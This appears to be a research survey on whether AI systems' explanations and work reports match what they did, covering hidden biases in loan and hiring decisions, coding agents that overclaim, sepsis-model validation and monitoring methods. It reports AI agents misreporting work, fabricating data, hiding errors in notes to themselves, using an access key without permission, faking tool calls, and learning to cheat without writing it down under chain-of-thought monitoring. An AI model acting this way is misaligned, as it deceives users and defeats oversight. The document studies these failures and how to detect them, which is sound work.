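By the usual 5% standard, any value above 3.84 is significant. At that level, testing 100 irrelevant factors would produce about five false findings. The pipeline prevents this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors. With 100 factors, the statistic has to exceed about 12.1, so the result from the noisier model would not be significant. The pipeline also stops testing a factor early if the evidence is already strong enough or the factor has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

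### Results for seven models

Across the three tasks, the pipeline flagged 52 unmentioned biases in seven models released in 2025:

| Task | What the models favoured | Models affected | Shift in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
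| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

The 52 findings include repeats, because the pipeline often tested the same bias in several ways, for instance by changing a first name or a pronoun.

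Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose loan decisions favoured minority religions, cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs in which its decision flipped. Ethnicity shifted its approvals by 6 points, but it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flips. One synthetic applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. Claude treated the income as possible fraud and rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American.

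Models mentioned most of the factors that affected their decisions. Of the 99 factors that significantly affected loan decisions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the pipeline removed 96 because the model cited them. Some cited factors had far larger effects than any in the table. In hiring, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and models cited it in every pair where the decision flipped. Whether a model mentions a factor can also depend on the task. Good English was an unmentioned factor in loan decisions, but in a hiring test it raised acceptance by 21.5 points and the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

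In one comparison, reasoning training did not make a model more likely to mention these biases. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model built from the same base, each had three unmentioned biases in loan decisions, and they cited almost the same share of the factors that affected their decisions (97.0% and 97.2%). This differs sharply from Chua and Evans's result with planted cues, perhaps because a model can recognise an inserted cue more easily than a preference learned in training.

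All the gender biases favoured women, and all the biases about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task covered only a software engineering job, so the results might differ for nurses or chief executives.

### Weak points in the search

The edited cases are not always natural. Loan applicants rarely state that they are Caucasian, and one application paired the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. A model might respond to the oddity of such wording as well as to its content. Rewriting the edits can also change the size of the measured effect. In a check on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers regenerated the edits three times for nine factors. The direction of the effect never changed, but one estimate of a preference for women ranged from 0.2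 to 2.0 points.

Language models also do most of the checking. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5-mini matched their consensus on 84 of them. It tended to treat a passing mention as a stated reason, so it probably removed some real hidden biases. The researchers also instructed Gemma 3 27B to act on certain biases and either hide or state them. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and removed all 40 that it was told to state.

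The researchers count a factor as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, by far the most open of the seven models about demographics, sometimes mentioned a loan applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that statement was a false denial, but the pipeline would count it as disclosure.

The choice of 30% as the threshold makes little difference, because models tend to cite a factor either rarely or most of the time. A bigger problem is that the percentage covers all flips, including those that the factor did not cause. In the example with 150 and 60 flips, the edit may have caused only the surplus of 90, and chance may have caused the other 120. If the model cited the factor in 63 of those 90 flips, it would have disclosed the factor's influence in 70% of the cases where there was any.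 But 63 is only 30% of all 210 flips, so the pipeline would report the factor as unmentioned.

This does not explain away the religion effect. The published significance level implies roughly 350 flips with a surplus of about 90, and Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the 350, or about 43. Even if all 43 were among the 90 flips that religion caused, Claude would still have left religion out of about half of those 90.

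The researchers describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict tests filter out borderline findings. This is good reason to think they missed some biases, but not to think they underestimated the ones they found. An effect that only just passes a strict test is more likely to be an overestimate, since luck may have helped it pass.

The pipeline can also miss any factor that o3 does not propose. When the researchers ran the loan task five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice. A run that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

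### Models that reject stereotypes and act on them

Researchers can also ask a model about its attitudes directly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on existing tests of explicit bias. When a question about two social groups did not contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 gave the correct response, that the information was insufficient, 98% of the time. In earlier work, GPT-4 had mostly refused to agree with stereotypes.

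The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. If the stereotype links label $a$ with words of type $A$ and label $b$ with words of type $B$, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)} + \frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)} - 1$$

where $N(a,A)$ is the number of type-$A$ words that received label $a$. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In one response, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With "black" and "white" as the labels, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", a score of 1.

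Part of that last result may come from ordinary uses of "black" and "dark" that don't refer to people. The bias shrank but did not disappear when the researchers used African names. Across eight models, they found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

They also tested for bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. The decisions were less stereotyped than the word choices, but the average bias was again significant.

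This is the opposite of the later hiring results, in which models favoured Black candidates. Both the models and the task differ. GPT-4 showed minimal bias in a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, but the bias appeared when it had to divide two roles between two people. A test that considers one application at a time could therefore miss a bias in who gets the better job.

The contrast between GPT-4's stated views and its behavior is also weaker than it looks, because the explicit tests did not ask about the same choices. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) proposes a closer comparison, in which a model takes an association test and then reflects on the bias in its own answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces the biased associations themselves in some cases but not all.

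### Concealment or ignorance

When a model's explanation leaves out an influence on its answer, the omission does not show whether the model hid the influence or could not detect it. Models can hide an influence when instructed to. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican. Its reasoning often mentioned the role, in up to 89% of the relevant responses. When the prompt instructed it not to reveal the role, it stopped mentioning the three roles that significantly changed its answers, and their effect did not shrink. The loan and hiring prompts contained no such instruction, so this result does not show why models left out the influence in those tests.

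When a model in the planted-hint tests discusses the hint in its thinking but omits it from its answer, the omission cannot be due to ignorance of the hint. It may still be innocent, since a short answer leaves out most of the thinking behind it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be accurate but incomplete, and no explanation lists every influence.

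That defence is weaker for the loan decisions. Claude gave the janitor's income as a reason to reject one application and approve the other, so the income alone cannot explain the difference. Claude saw each application separately, so it may still have been unaware of the inconsistency. Like the shoppers who preferred the right-most stockings, it could give a plausible reason without knowing what had influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks's edits to hidden states show that some models represent a candidate's race, but a model could use that information without being able to tell that it had.

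Some models not only omit an influence but also give a different account of their choice. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes tests in which models had to choose activities at random but favoured the ones they preferred. They rarely admitted this in their reasoning and instead presented the choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness. A claim to have chosen at random is false if the choices are biased, but a model that cannot detect its own preference might make it in good faith.

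## Observed agents: whether work reports match the work

A single log can be enough to show that an agent did not read a file, whereas it takes many choices to show that a model did not choose at random. Studies from 2026 compared such logs with agents' reports to users and found many false or unsupported claims, most of which made the work look more complete or successful than it was.

### Reviews with unread files

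Smyth and colleagues built five tasks to measure such claims, including the reviews of a payments service and of 240 proofs described earlier. In the other three, an agent audits the security of a billing service, reviews the configuration of an organisation's infrastructure, or plans a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. The researchers ran eight commercial models in their developers' own command-line programs and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything, and asked them to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

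A program counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file, even if the agent skipped the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of untouched files. If a review was incomplete, the model labelled the report an admission if it disclosed the gap, an omission if it did not mention it, and an overclaim if it falsely claimed full coverage.

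Even by this lenient count, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Their reports on those 774 runs divide as follows:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
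| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and overclaims as misleading. By that standard, the share of incomplete runs that ended in a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false statement, so it would rank as the most honest if only false statements counted, but it gave no warning in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 never left the subject out, but it made false claims more often than it admitted that its work was incomplete.

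### Missed defects

The researchers planted 15 defects across the five tasks. Agents missed 32% of the defects in their files when they had touched every file, 42% when they had a gap in coverage but left it out of the report, and 58% when they falsely claimed full coverage. Most of the extra misses probably come from unread text, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when every relevant line had appeared in a tool result and 1.8% otherwise. The false claim does not cause the misses, but it misleads the user into thinking that nothing is left to check.

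Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77% of the defects, so an honest report can accompany very poor work. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to use subagents or to work alone. With subagents, the models reported 69.6% of planted defects, up from 49.9%, and left 195 of 600 reviews incomplete, down from 342. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews had misleading reports, up from 80.7%. Misleading reports still fell overall, from 46% of runs to about 31%, because the models completed many more reviews.

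### Reports from everyday programming

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used data closer to ordinary use. They took one report from each of a set of randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared its claims with the log up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

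A claim counts as "unfaithful" if it contradicts the records or goes beyond what they establish, so some unfaithful claims may be true. The true share of affected reports could exceed 37%, because the researchers could not settle claims whose evidence was missing and may have overlooked others. The developers in SWE-chat work in public repositories and chose to log their sessions, so agents on private commercial projects may behave differently.

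To see what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that an agent had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them:

| Category | Claims | Forms it takes (number of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Calling unfinished work complete (110); promising behaviour under conditions the code does not handle (71); treating a limited check as proof that a feature works (56) |
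| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unproven cause (25); wrong technical rule (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

Some claims belong in more than one category. The shares also describe only the problems that users noticed, and some errors are easier to notice than others. Users will complain about a feature that fails when they try it, but they may never return to a wrong explanation of an old bug.

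Many of these agents had done real work but overstated the results. One tested a plugin with a simulated client and reported that it should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user ran it. Another announced that a production service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check that passed had tested an older version. Someone who looked only for passing checks would have accepted both reports.

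Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Part of that difference may be annoyance at broken software rather than at the false report.

Yang and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each report with its log and simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. Their own detector, FaithDetector, uses the same model but guides it through the categories in the table. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound claims. In one case, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because there was no separate check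 that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

These figures cover only claims the annotators could settle, and the annotators may have made some of the same mistakes as the detector. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories, because the two procedures differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest the logs contain enough information to expose most of these claims, even though the agents' reports did not disclose them.

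### What an admission is worth

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. Five models each worked on 25 tasks, such as creating a program that translates scientific papers. The researchers checked 42 final reports from tasks to build an agent from scratch and 19 from tasks to improve an agent's score. In six of the 42 and three of the 19, the agent said it had completed work, but its own records contradicted this. The records did not contradict any report in which an agent admitted partial failure.

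This suggests that an agent's admission that it has not finished is much more informative than a claim of success. An agent may write "done" whether or not it has finished, but it seldom reports unfinished work when the work is complete.

The file-review data show how little a claim of success can be worth. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed full coverage in 409. Even if the report on every complete run claimed full coverage, the share of such claims that were true would be only

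$$\frac{366}{366 + 409} = 0.47$$

A user who read such a claim had less than an even chance that the agent had touched every file.

The absence of an admission was hardly more informative. Agents disclosed 152 of 774 incomplete reviews, so as failure warnings their self-reports had a recall of 20%. The reports that admitted nothing covered the other 622 incomplete reviews and at most 366 complete ones. At least 63% of the reviews without an admission were therefore incomplete, compared with 67.9% of all reviews.

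There is less evidence that admissions are reliable. The file-review study could not detect false admissions, because it put every complete run in one category whatever the report claimed. Wang and colleagues could detect them and found none, but at most 52 of their 61 reports were admissions. With so few, they could have found none even if about 6% of admissions were false. AI agents also proposed the labels in that study, although the researchers reviewed them.

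The asymmetry also depends on what led the model to make the admission. Introspection adapters often produce descriptions of habits a model does not have. A developer who rewards admissions without checking them could similarly train a model to report faults that its work does not have. An admission that follows a challenge may be weaker evidence than a volunteered one, because the model might only be agreeing with the user. A true admission can also leave out the most serious gap.

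### Accurate reports of a misleading record

Only nine of the 61 reports in *AgentSWE* contradicted the records, but most of the work was poor. The programs that agents built from scratch scored 11.2 out of 100 on average when the researchers ran them on new cases. Eleven of them had scored at least 90 on the two examples the agent could see, but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. An agent could have accurately reported its score on the visible examples and still given its user a false impression.

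In such a case, the log does not directly record the failure, because the failure appears only in later use. A careful agent could have warned that two examples were too few to establish much. But comparing the report with the log would reveal no error in the reported score.

The programs could also overstate their results. In another group of tasks, agents added features to existing products, and 13 of the 33 modified products reported outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted. One documentation tool reported that its run was complete although four of its five required kinds of output were empty every time. For at least one product in this group, the instructions said that a false claim would score worse than an honest report of failure.

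### The cases OpenAI disclosed

The studies so far count false reports but do not examine whether the model meant to mislead. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* provides some evidence on intent. (Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend.) It was published on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Three of the cases involve false accounts of work.

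The most direct case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the file-review study. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*, during its training the model wrote notes to itself to hide errors from its user and invented historical data to cover up its mistakes. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* adds that the notes included instructions to make up missing data and hide inconsistencies between versions of the source material. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes many such cases, in which the model addressed the notes to later instances of itself.

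In another case, an agent had to answer routine questions about earnings in a California county. It used, without permission, an access key it had found online, and still could not find the figures. It then made some up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source.

A third agent had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the right answer but could not supply a citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A user who followed the link could easily have mistaken the page for independent confirmation.

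The other three cases have less to do with work reports. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its constraints, and OpenAI found at least 27 affected notes. In the other two, agents improvised ways of communicating or sharing files that their developers had not intended.

Six selected cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, because they come without a count of the runs in which nothing similar happened. OpenAI found them during training and evaluation, so they are also weak evidence of what customers encounter. TheWrap quotes the company as wanting to publish such reports even before it has fully explained or corrected the behaviour, so a report may describe what happened without establishing why.

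METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had also noted cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, partly from incidents that OpenAI had shared with it. METR was somewhat reassured that these tendencies were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It thinks this suggests OpenAI would also catch more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training could push a model to conceal its intentions.

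That argument is reasonable for concealment that a model writes down, but weaker for concealment that leaves no written sign, because OpenAI would not have detected it. The disclosed cases cannot show how much went undetected.

### Lost context, reward or concealment

Lack of space cannot explain why agents left files unopened in the logged file reviews. All the files for each task fit in every commercial model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest task filled 76% of the smallest window, and the others filled at most 27%. An agent might still give a false report because it has lost track of what it did, since a model may make poor use of a long record.

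Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read almost all of it. If they had merely lost count of a few files, false claims should have been concentrated in nearly complete reviews. Real loss of information is more plausible when subagents do the reading, because the main agent may receive only a summary. That could help explain why misleading reports were more common among incomplete reviews when the researchers required subagents.

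Smyth and colleagues favour explanations based on training, and they describe two possibilities. A grader that cannot see the work may score a confident report higher than one that admits a gap, in which case training directly rewards the false claim. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false reports would appear only on longer jobs.

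Both accounts predict the same logs from the finished model. Telling them apart would require the developer's training records or an experiment that trains similar models with different graders. Models may become silent even if the reward doesn't favour silence, since Feng and colleagues found in experiments that disclosure can drift widely when the reward doesn't depend on it.

Some evidence suggests that grading affects how accurately models report their work. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, an older model, made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because the reviews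 were long but possible to complete, and training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to them.

Deliberate concealment is easiest to establish when a model writes about it. If a model writes a note instructing a later instance to hide a particular error, it must have had information about that error at the time, so ignorance cannot explain a later failure to report it. Reward may still be the underlying cause, because training may have taught the model to conceal errors. The absence of a note is not evidence that a false report was an honest mistake.

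Anthropic says its researchers approach this question, when a model acts against its operator's wishes in a simulation, by considering what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning. They treat that reasoning with caution. In the file reviews, the logs show that an agent could have opened the remaining files or admitted that it had not, but they rarely show what the model believed when it wrote that it had read everything.

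A log also shows only that a text reached the model, not whether the model checked it. In Smyth and colleagues' side test with a single defective proof, when the model approved the proof, it claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found every step justified, but the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. The log would confirm that the model received the whole proof, so a coverage test would pass a report that was plainly wrong.

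All these comparisons assume that the log is genuine, so they can expose a false report only if the agent cannot alter the log as well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a security test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some agents had expected the scoring program to inspect those transcripts.

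## Technical checks that do not rely on the system's word

If an agent can fake entries in its own log, checking its report against that log may not expose a false report. Other checks use either evidence the system does not write, such as what later happened to a patient, or a review of its work by another model or a person. These checks can find failures the system never reports, but a check adds little if it misses the same failures as the system's own report.

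### Outcomes and random samples

A hospital can compare a tool's warnings with which patients later fell ill, and a bank can compare its fraud scores with later complaints. This catches confident mistakes whatever their cause, including those that left no trace inside the system. It requires outcomes that arrive soon enough to act on and that measure the right thing. A comparison with medical costs, for example, would have missed the bias in the health-cost tool.

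For many outputs, such as a summary of a contract, no outcome ever arrives. Reviewers can then check a random sample. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks find no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 random checks find no failures, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

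Finding no failures in 300 checked outputs puts the failure rate below about 1%, but at a rate of 1%, a system that produces a million outputs a month still fails 10,000 times. A disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would be absent from 97% of samples of 300. If only 15 of the 300 cases come from a minority group, the failure rate in that group could be as high as 18%. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, it rises to about 2%.

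A user who rechecks only the outputs the system flags should also check a sample of the unflagged ones, because those contain the errors the system did not report.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that impairs the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

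Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33%. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Staff could not have found the missed cases by reading the scores, because a low score looks the same whether or not the patient has sepsis.

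The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the shortfall in accuracy to how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The outside researchers excluded scores made after a clinician had intervened.

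Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study's findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a less meaningful definition of sepsis.

Epic released a new version in August 2022 that used an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's, a health-care news outlet, that it had begun work on this version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so the study's publication cannot have prompted the work.

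*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, up from 7% to 14%. But the score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. As of August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original model.

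Even this careful test could miss errors, because its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If both the doctors and the model missed a case, the test would count the model's low score as correct. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, making the alert more likely to count as correct, although sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

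*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools, not just the sepsis model, generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and that their results varied widely between studies.

### Watching for changed cases

A model can also get worse after a successful test. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the original sepsis model's predictive value had dropped significantly over time. Drift monitoring tries to warn of such declines earlier by checking for distribution shift instead of waiting for outcomes. For example, when a bank starts using its fraud classifier in a market with less fraud, the share of high scores falls. This change can't be seen in any single score, but a monitor can detect it by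 comparing batches of scores.

One common method turns each case $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$ and measures the distance between the averages of an old batch and a new one:

$$D^2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i^{old}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i^{new}) \right\rVert^2$$

Two batches always differ a little by chance. The monitor therefore pools them, splits the pool at random into two groups many times, and raises an alarm if the distance between the original batches is larger than nearly all the distances between the random groups.

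In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried this on past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted which patients would die within two weeks, and the monitor compared batches of its predictions. It detected changes in the number of two kinds of blood test that one hospital ran. These changes had lowered the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases by about 0.12. The monitor found no shift when it treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, but it found one in April 2020 when it used a moving two-week window. Updating the model after such alarms improved its predictions during the pandemic.

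An alarm does not show that the model has become less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two classifiers for chest X-rays. If $h$ is the network's hidden state and its last layer computes $Wh + b$, then any change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ leaves the output alone:

$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b$$

The researchers made six changes of this kind, none of which altered any diagnosis. A monitor on the hidden states raised an alarm every time, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for instance by blurring them, the hidden-state monitor raised alarms in 97% of conditions and the output monitor in 52%. Simple shifts in the average output best predicted one measure of lost accuracy, but the hidden states better predicted two others. Both classifiers had failed the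 study's own accuracy requirement, so the results are more useful for working out how to test monitors than for choosing one for a hospital.

Drift monitoring also misses any failure that was there from the start, because the reference batch contains it too. It would not have exposed the sepsis model's poor performance in its first week of use. It also misses the change when fraudsters learn to make their payments look ordinary, because the cases look the same as before while the right answers change.

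### Second models and shared errors

A second model can check the first model's work during the job or as soon as it ends. To see how much evidence such a monitor would have, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers judge that an independent reader of this evidence could have caught many of the errors, though they base this on past records rather than a trial of a monitor.

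They also describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, although anyone reading the log could have seen the problem.

A text search is enough to detect some failures. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer. No agent had written that answer, so none could have reported on it.

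How much a monitor adds to self-reports depends on whether it misses the same failures:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{report misses}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{report misses})$$

Suppose that each misses 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If the monitor misses 60% of the failures that the report misses, both miss 12%:

| Of 1,000 failures | Independent errors | Shared errors |
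|---|---|---|
| Missed by the report | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by the monitor | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by both | 40 | 120 |

The monitor has the same recall in both columns, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference. The shared errors in the last column correspond to a correlation of 0.5.

Measured correlations between language models can be at least that high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. They converted the average error correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

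$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

On one set of 400 pairs, they found:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

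The three models in the third row come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using a monitor from another company therefore does not guarantee independent errors. Adding the five open models to the six frontier models made the errors more varied and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, but the three models in the third row alone reached 93.3%.

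Mistakes in the reference answers may explain part of the correlation, because accurate judges would all appear wrong on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they tested this on the small open models, which make many more errors of their own.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger group of older models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, although some wrong options are more plausible than others. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used to grade another's, the grader tended to overrate weaker models because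 it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Changing the type of monitor may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built for grading made errors that correlated with those of general language models.

These studies compare judges with each other, but Lee and colleagues compared a monitor with agents' self-reports in their experiment with a reporting tool, and found less overlap. The monitor rated many of the attacks it missed as less suspicious than a typical honest run, yet the trained agents reported a large share of them. Combining the two methods was most robust to adversarial prompting. These agents were specially trained to report, so the overlap could be larger for ordinary agents.

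### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought can reveal an intention that is hard to infer from actions alone. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor a reasoning model for cheating while it was being trained on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating they were looking for when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only actions and answers. When the researchers penalised the reasoning model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

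The check works only if a reader can follow the written reasoning and it includes the factors that influenced the decision. A monitor can't flag an influence that is missing from the text, such as the applicant's race in the hiring tests.

Researchers call a model's behaviour monitorable if an observer can detect it from the available text. An analysis of the training of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1, found no material loss of monitorability on average, though monitorability fell on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to company documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

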